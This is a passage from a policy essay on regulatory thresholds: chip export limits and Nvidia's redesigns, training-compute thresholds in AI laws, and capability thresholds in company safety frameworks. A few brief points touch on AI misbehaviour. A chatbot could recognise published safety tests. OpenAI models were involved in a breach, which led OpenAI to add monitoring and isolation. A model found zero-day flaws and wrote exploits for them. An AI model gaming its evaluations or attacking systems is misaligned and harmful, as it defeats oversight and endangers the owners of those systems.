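The bureau had considered how companies might adjust these figures. According to an official note reproduced by GOMSA (2026), a chip's score is the highest it gets at any bit length. Chip companies also advertise speeds that rely on skipping zeros. Using those speeds would double the A100's score, but the note uses the speed without this shortcut.

The A100 was only 4% over the limit for processing speed and exactly at the limit for link speed, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of the two speeds. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full computing speed but a lower link speed of 400 GB/s. It modified the H100, the A100's much faster successor, in the same way to make the H800.

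| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16 bits) | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

These are Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of each chip. The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold, but it was legal to sell to China because its links to other chips were slower. Link speed matters when a company trains one large model on many chips, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but it matters little for work that fits on a single chip.

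### The October 2023 revision and the H20

A year later the bureau revised its limits, explaining that chips below the first ones "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the limit on link speed. According to the National Law Review, it restricted a chip that exceeded either a performance limit or a limit on "performance density". This brought both the A800 and the H800 under the controls.

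Performance density is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) says the measure was meant to prevent workarounds. If only the score were limited, a company could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, for the buyer to connect. A limit on density would prevent this, because the small chips would have the same density as the large one. A company could lower the density by spreading the same circuits over a larger chip, but that is expensive. Adding cheap silicon made with an older process wouldn't lower the density, because only silicon made with advanced processes counts towards the area.

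For data centre chips, the limits fitted together like this:

| Processing score | Restricted if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | Never |

Nvidia then produced the H20 for China. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the second line of the table. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, which is legal at that score but would not have been at 2,400. Link speed no longer counted, so Nvidia raised it back to 900 GB/s.

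The same thing happened with gaming cards, which the rule also restricted if they scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,280. Within about two months, Nvidia had a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,710.

### What the score leaves out

The H20 does less than a sixth as many calculations per second as the H100, but it has higher memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory. Bandwidth matters most for running a model, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that the developer set in training.

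A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it to write each token for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each weight. The H20 can calculate fast enough for more than 1,000 tokens a second, so its processors are idle most of the time while it reads the weights from memory.

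This changes when a chip serves many people at once, because it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for everybody. Calculation then becomes the bottleneck:

| Users served at once | H20: most tokens per second, all users | H100: most tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 10 | 571 | 479 |
| 100 | 1,057 | 4,786 |

These figures are simplified upper limits. The chip also has to store and read the text of each user's conversation, which favours the H20 when conversations are long, because its memory is both larger and faster. But the table shows why the processing score predicts a chip's usefulness for training much better than its usefulness for running a model. Training needs an enormous amount of calculation, which the H20 does slowly.

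### When the redesigned chip is worse

Nvidia's two redesigns did not necessarily defeat the government's rules, because a redesign can serve a rule's purpose if the new product is less dangerous than the old one. A Chinese company would need about 6,700 H20s to match the calculating speed of 1,000 H100s, along with the buildings, electricity and networking to run them. If it could get only 1,000 H20s, it would have 15% of the computing power. This reduction corresponds to the last factor in the multiplication from the assault weapons case, the share of harm avoided by a switch to the substitute. That share could be as high as 85% for training, but it is roughly zero for serving a few users.

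There is some evidence that even the milder redesign hindered AI developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, which left fewer for calculation. Some of those units would have been needed for communication on H100s too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips, not money.

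However, V3 was close to the best American models of its time, and DeepSeek trained it in about two months. The H800 was therefore not enough worse than the H100 to keep a capable company far behind. The H20 is a better example of a successful limit, at least for the purpose that the bureau stated in 2023. That purpose has since become a less reliable guide to what matters, because developers now do much of their training by having a model write huge numbers of trial answers and learn from the good ones. Writing the answers uses a chip in much the same way as running a finished model, which the H20 does comparatively well.

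Officials had also tried to discourage redesigns by threatening to ban them. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and the chip could still do AI, she would restrict it the next day. But the government took 16 months to restrict the H20. A company can earn a lot in that time, so designing a product may be worthwhile even if the company expects the government to ban it.

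### The rules in December 2026

When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it used two markers that were not in the 2023 rule. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. By July, the government had assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

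In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out the following month, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials now decide each application for China case by case if the chip has a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that miss either limit still face a presumption of refusal.

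The bureau appears to have set these limits to fit existing products. The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD's specifications give the MI325X a score of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, just under the limits.

Nvidia would have trouble designing another special chip for China under this rule. A chip exported under it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter has to explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, so a chip that nobody buys in the United States could not go to China.

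The rule is therefore harder to design around than its predecessors, but much more permissive. The H200 has 6.7 times the processing score of the H20, which the government was restricting nine months earlier. The bureau justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters of the older policy can reasonably answer that a well-drafted limit does little good if the chips that matter fall below it.

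The more permissive policy had little effect at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. By then China was restricting imports itself, and Chinese chips had taken much of the market. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

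Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia processor could also rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) explains. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the bureau requires a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though a subsidiary that rents a chip doesn't need to buy one.

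The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the renting of advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The Commerce Secretary considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries "higher-than-normal" (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

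Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "a large amount" as a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined score of 32 million. A company would need a licence to rent that many, but it could rent 750 H200s without one and do the same amount of training in about five months.

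It could also try renting from several data centres and staying below the limit at each. The bureau anticipated this and counts data centres together if they share work over a network as if they were one. Separate sites would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, but they would work well enough for running a model, since each site can answer its own users. Another possible gap is an exemption for systems that recommend products or posts. Shops and social media companies run these systems on the same kinds of chips, so somebody would have to check that the chips were really being used for recommendations. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

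### Finding a cheap redesign in advance

A drafter could have predicted the A800 without inside knowledge, by reading the A100's data sheet and noticing that the rule covered only chips that met both conditions. A legislature could test any draft rule this way by paying a few engineers to design the cheapest product that escapes the rule and still causes the harm.

Suppose a bill is meant to stop companion chatbots from encouraging users to hurt themselves. It requires an annual safety test for any chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and has more than a million monthly users. A laboratory sends the chatbot a published set of messages and grades the replies. The engineers could start with these questions:

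1. **Which products are just over the line, and how cheaply could they move?** A chatbot with 1.05 million users could stop accepting new ones for a while. A chatbot with 50 million could not escape that way.

2. **Does a product have to meet every condition, or only one?** Here it has to meet both, so a company with 50 million users could avoid the test by removing the memory.

3. **Would the redesigned product do less harm?** It might, if users become less attached to a chatbot that forgets them. But the company could store the conversations on the user's phone and send them back with each message. Its lawyers would say that the chatbot remembers nothing, and the user would notice no difference.

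4. **Can the company divide the product?** It could run three brands with 900,000 users each. The bill could prevent this by counting all the users of one company's chatbots together.

5. **What makes the harm worse but isn't part of the marker?** Perhaps it is the hours a person spends talking to the chatbot, or a realistic voice. The company can increase these as much as it likes without affecting whether the bill applies.

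6. **Can the product recognise the test?** It easily could if the messages are published. The laboratory should write new ones each year, send them from ordinary accounts and compare the replies with a sample of real conversations.

7. **Can people get the same thing somewhere else?** Some users would switch to a foreign website or a model they can run at home. If those are the users most at risk, even a test that no company can cheat will protect fewer people than the number of chatbots tested would suggest.

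## Setting a threshold in training compute

The obvious way for a developer to avoid a compute threshold is to train its model less, but that usually makes the model weaker. Most other markers can be avoided with less of a sacrifice. The maker of the TEC-9 pistol, for example, could leave the thread off the barrel without losing anything its customers cared about. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the difficulty of avoiding a compute threshold among the reasons why training compute is currently the best marker for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention.

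The main argument for a compute threshold is that capability has risen with compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Models that predict better have also tended to do better at other tasks, including some that would help an attacker. Compute is also a practical measure, because developers know the figure before training and the company that owns the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A high threshold also spares small companies, because compute is expensive.

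Heim and Koessler accept that a capability test is a closer measure of risk than training compute. But a test comes later and takes much more work. They would therefore use compute to decide which models a developer must report and test, and use the test results to decide which safeguards it needs.

### Counting the operations

For each token of text, running a model takes about two operations per parameter, which is another word for the model's weights. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

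training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 in American laws.

An outsider could instead estimate the compute from chip time. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time, which would come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations at the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Meta also reported that its chips ran at only 38–43% of that speed, which lowers the estimate to 4.2–4.7 × 10^25. The two methods differ by up to a quarter, which wouldn't matter here because the nearest thresholds are much further away. But an inspector who assumed the chips ran at top speed would wrongly put the model above 10^26.

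Deciding which training to count is harder. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then improve it in further stages (post-training). Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because in 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% to the total compute, and the largest case they knew of added about 14%. Developers also repeat the later stages many times, which would make a running total inconvenient to keep. Most lawmakers still decided to count everything. California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

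### The figures in AI laws

Nearly every American law and bill on frontier models uses the same training compute threshold. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes takes effect on the same day as the amended New York law. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same threshold, as does a 2025 bill on testing advanced AI described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

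| Law or bill | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
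| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| 2025 federal testing bill | 10^26 | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Proposed |

The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses a "systemic risk", but its developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. Under the American state laws, a model above 10^26 is a frontier model, and its developer can dispute only how much compute was used.

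Whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 operations makes a large difference to who must comply. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the smaller sum, and both costs will fall as chips improve.

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Kumar and Manning forecast that year, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, that 103–306 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45–148 above 10^26. Many of those models will be far behind the frontier by then. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are already obsolete, and nobody is likely to choose them to plan an attack when much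 better models are available. The EU threshold therefore covers too many models if its purpose is to find the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

That doesn't show that 10^26 operations is the right threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude obsolete models also excludes some capable models trained with less compute. How many capable models it misses depends on how much the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

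### More efficient training

Developers make training more efficient by cleaning up their data, changing the model's design or adjusting the training procedure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years with

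10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

About five weeks after that, a developer could match it while staying below the EU's threshold as well.

The rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and each year's published methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest training runs used only 10^19 operations. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones, so the gain at the frontier is probably bigger.

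At the other extreme is a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It concerns how quickly compute requirements fall for a capability that somebody has already reached, which is the relevant question for a threshold. But one commenter objected that the method produced separate estimates ranging from 1.15 to more than 19,000, and that such a spread made it unreliable. The choice of rate matters a great deal:

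| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute to match a 10^26 model after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, a threshold that a legislature sets today would be out of date within one or two elections.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

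OpenAI published data in November 2026 that might suggest much faster progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a "perplexity" of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

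In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

Loss falls when a developer uses compute more efficiently, but it also falls when the developer uses more compute, so it would be a mistake to conclude that efficiency is improving seven times as fast as before. The extra compute counts toward a compute threshold, so it doesn't weaken the threshold. Suppose a new model reaches a loss that the old methods would have needed 30 times the previous model's compute to reach. If the developer used 6 times the previous model's compute, its methods have become 5 times as efficient. If it used 30 times as much, its methods haven't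 improved, though the loss curve looks the same.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation of the change. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then began making good use of chips it had not been able to use well before. The sudden fall would then be the result of both more compute and efficiency gains that had built up gradually.

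This seems plausible, though gw doesn't claim to be certain. It would still make a threshold hard to keep up to date. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. If a company releases two years of improvements in one model, a threefold yearly gain appears as a ninefold jump, and a regulator watching that company's products would have very little warning.

### Reasoning training

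Pretraining matters less than it did when lawmakers chose these thresholds. Developers now follow it with reasoning training, in which a model learns from its own successful answers. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch AI thinks the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pretraining instead.

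DeepSeek provides an example that falls below both thresholds. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek then used reasoning training to turn V3 into R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimates that this added about a fifth to V3's training compute, bringing the total to about 4 × 10^24 operations. The training raised the model's score on a mathematics contest for American school students from 10% to 71%. DeepSeek's R1, a more polished version released in January 2025, performed about as well as o1. The total compute was still less than half of the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one.

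Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, is above the EU threshold, even though V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the compute. A threshold of 10^25 therefore misses the stronger model. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover both, but also many harmless models.

Counting reasoning training helps as companies do more of it. Epoch AI wrote that the compute spent on it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of a frontier model's total. The legislatures that counted every stage of training therefore made a better choice than the one Heim and Koessler recommended. But a simple total counts all operations equally, and an operation spent on reasoning training has been worth far more than one spent on pretraining. Nobody knows exactly how much more, and the ratio probably depends on how good the pretrained model is and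 how much reasoning training it has already had.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Pachocki would like developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Loss has an advantage over compute as a marker because it accounts for gains in efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the loss stays the same.

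However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss data in reply. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Chatbots improved noticeably over the same period.

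In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly downloadable reasoning models improved when their pretraining loss stayed the same. They improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, with a range of 35–75%. A limit on loss might therefore slow progress by about half at most. The real effect could be smaller because companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan warned. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

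Loss is also harder to compare between companies. Developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. A government could require everyone to use the same test text and measure loss per character, but it would have to keep the text secret, since a developer could lower its loss by training on it. Counting training operations is crude, but it doesn't require a secret test.

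### Computing after release

Some of o1-high's advantage over GPT-4o came from the computing it used while answering. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies will often solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, and a user can also run it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a computer system each time it tries, and the user can check automatically whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

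1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and its attempts therefore aren't fully independent. But the model's training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or a hundred.

Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. Users can build such systems themselves after a model's release. None of the thresholds in the table includes the computing used to run a model, and it's hard to see how one could. A developer can't know in advance how much its customers will spend on running the model, and two customers may use the same model very differently. A separate rule could cover the company that runs the computers.

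### Distilled and modified models

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the compute. Both models were simple language models from the late 2010s, and distillation may lose more performance when the large model can do harder tasks. But frontier companies now routinely distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta made two of its Llama 4 models this way.

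When a small model is distilled from a large one, regulators usually count only the small model's own training. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24. A state with a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the large model, even if the small one can do nearly everything that worried the legislature. This gap is more serious when another company makes the small model by collecting the large one's answers through an ordinary account than when the same company makes both, because that company already has to assess the large model's risks.

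Lawmakers could write a separate clause for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. To enforce a clause like this, regulators need a way to prove which model was distilled from which, but text from popular chatbots is now all over the internet, so most new models have been trained on a little text from several of them.

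Companies also build on models that others have released for download. California's definition counts the original training run toward a modified model's total, so a start-up that added 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would have made a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" by the computing that "the person has used" or intends to use, and the start-up used only 2 × 10^25. Because the duties apply to frontier developers, the start-up could argue that it is exempt even though it owns a frontier model.

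Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify that model, which is more than the EU's threshold for a new model, and remain outside the rule. The Commission presumably wanted to protect the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but a fixed fraction allows the most compute to those who modify the largest models.

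### Small specialised models

A model trained only on biology needs far less compute than a general one to become useful for biology. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Executive Order 14110 would have covered it, because the order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No law in the table that is still in force has a separate threshold for such models.

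Lowering California's threshold wouldn't be enough to cover such models, because SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A protein model might fail all three conditions. The law is under-inclusive here by design, which is defensible because the people who use biological models are mostly scientists, and because turning a protein design into a weapon takes skills that a general chatbot might teach but a protein model does not. Heim and Koessler also expect other rules to deal with part of this risk. If those rules don't exist, a legislature could bring back the order's two-part approach, with a lower threshold for models trained on especially dangerous material.

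### The SB 1047 veto

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them for serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His central argument was that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He asked whether the law should instead be based on a "system's actual risks", whatever its size.

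A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26. This is partly consistent with his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53's duties are much lighter, so covering a harmless model burdens its developer less. But lighter duties don't address his main objection, which was that the threshold would miss dangerous models.

Hooker (2024), then the head of Cohere's research lab, made a broader criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments had not justified the figures they chose. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from 2023 that several much smaller ones soon outperformed, including Llama 3 8B. The example is good but slightly misleading, because it compares the models' sizes. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters,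 but Meta trained it on over four times as much text. By the formula above, it took about a fifth of Falcon's compute:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

A fivefold improvement in less than a year is faster than the usual threefold estimate, though Falcon was inefficient even for its time. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that such thresholds would at least limit how many models are covered. A rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would apply to about 14–16 new models a year through 2028.

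### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought Hooker's paper lacked nuance, but they agree with her that compute is a poor measure of risk. They want to use it only to decide which models get a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after the veto, adds that assessing actual risks costs money, because somebody has to test each model for dangerous abilities. Without a filter, that would mean testing thousands of models that plainly don't have any. If a thorough test cost $500,000, testing 30 models would cost $15 million and testing 5,000 would cost $2.5 billion. A test that OpenAI could easily afford might force a start-up to close.

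This is a convincing answer to the charge of over-inclusion, since a harmless model that crosses the threshold is tested and then left alone. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets tested, so the charge of under-inclusion remains. If 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the tests detect 90% of those, the system finds 72% of all dangerous models. Better tests could raise that to 80% at most.

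Transformer answers this problem by arguing that dangerous abilities should appear first in the models with the most compute, so testing those models would give warning before smaller ones catch up. The length of the warning depends on how much compute the ability takes when it first appears. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that first appears at 3 × 10^26 operations will be possible below 10^26 a year later. One that first appears at 1.2 × 10^26 will do so in about two months.

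DeepSeek's R1 suggests that the warning can be short. It came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and its training compute was far below every threshold for general-purpose models. A company can fix a known weakness in its software in that time, but a legislature would struggle to hold a hearing. Still, o1 came first, and from one of the richest developers. Transformer had already considered that models like o1 might weaken the link between compute and capability, and suggested also covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article called this "a bit of a fudge", but the rule would have covered R1.

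The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, and it would let officials raise the threshold above 10^26 but not lower it. They would have to choose the figure that best covers the models posing a catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. If those gains made models at 5 × 10^25 dangerous, officials could publish that finding, but they would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

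## Setting a threshold in measured capabilities

A threshold based on tested ability would cover a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used. It would have treated DeepSeek's R1 like OpenAI's o1, since the two performed about equally well, and it would leave large but harmless models alone. The drawback is that somebody has to measure the ability, which takes five steps:

1. Name the ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers.
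2. Choose tests that stand for it, since nobody can let a model attack a real power grid to see what happens.
3. Draw out the model's best performance by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Researchers call this elicitation.
4. Set the score, or some other result, that counts as crossing the threshold.
5. Decide what the developer must do when a model crosses it.

Most capability thresholds so far come from companies' own safety frameworks, in which a developer names the abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it, but each developer chooses its own thresholds.

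### OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved OpenAI models and showed why a developer might need to act that early. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach, which suggests it happened somewhere those safeguards weren't running. OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved isolation and monitoring.

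In August 2026 OpenAI restated its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

This definition describes an effect and includes no score. Two engineers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened".

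The usual tests don't directly measure what the definition describes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the ones in OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In one, the model solves puzzles by breaking into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In another, it attacks 34 web applications that have known flaws, without seeing their code or a description of the flaws. In a third, it must attack 15 simulated networks from beginning to end. A model that fails all of these tests is unlikely to be Critical, but passing them doesn't show that a model can break into a real, well-protected system.

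InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software, so this is much better evidence than solving a puzzle. Somebody still had to judge whether the results would carry over to "many" other systems and how much the experts had contributed.

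In August, OpenAI could not "rule out" from its preliminary tests that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, after more tests, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed the model met the threshold. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections. The tests informed this decision, but it was still a judgment. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

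In this case, the judgment went against the company's short-term interest. The new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But leaders with the same discretion could have decided that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems, and an outsider would have struggled to prove them wrong.

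Companies can also change the threshold. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have an honest reason to revise a threshold, because it learns how the threshold should have been worded when a real model comes close to it. But a company that finds its threshold inconvenient would also revise it, and a legislature that relies on company frameworks can't easily tell which reason is behind a change.

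### From the score to the ability

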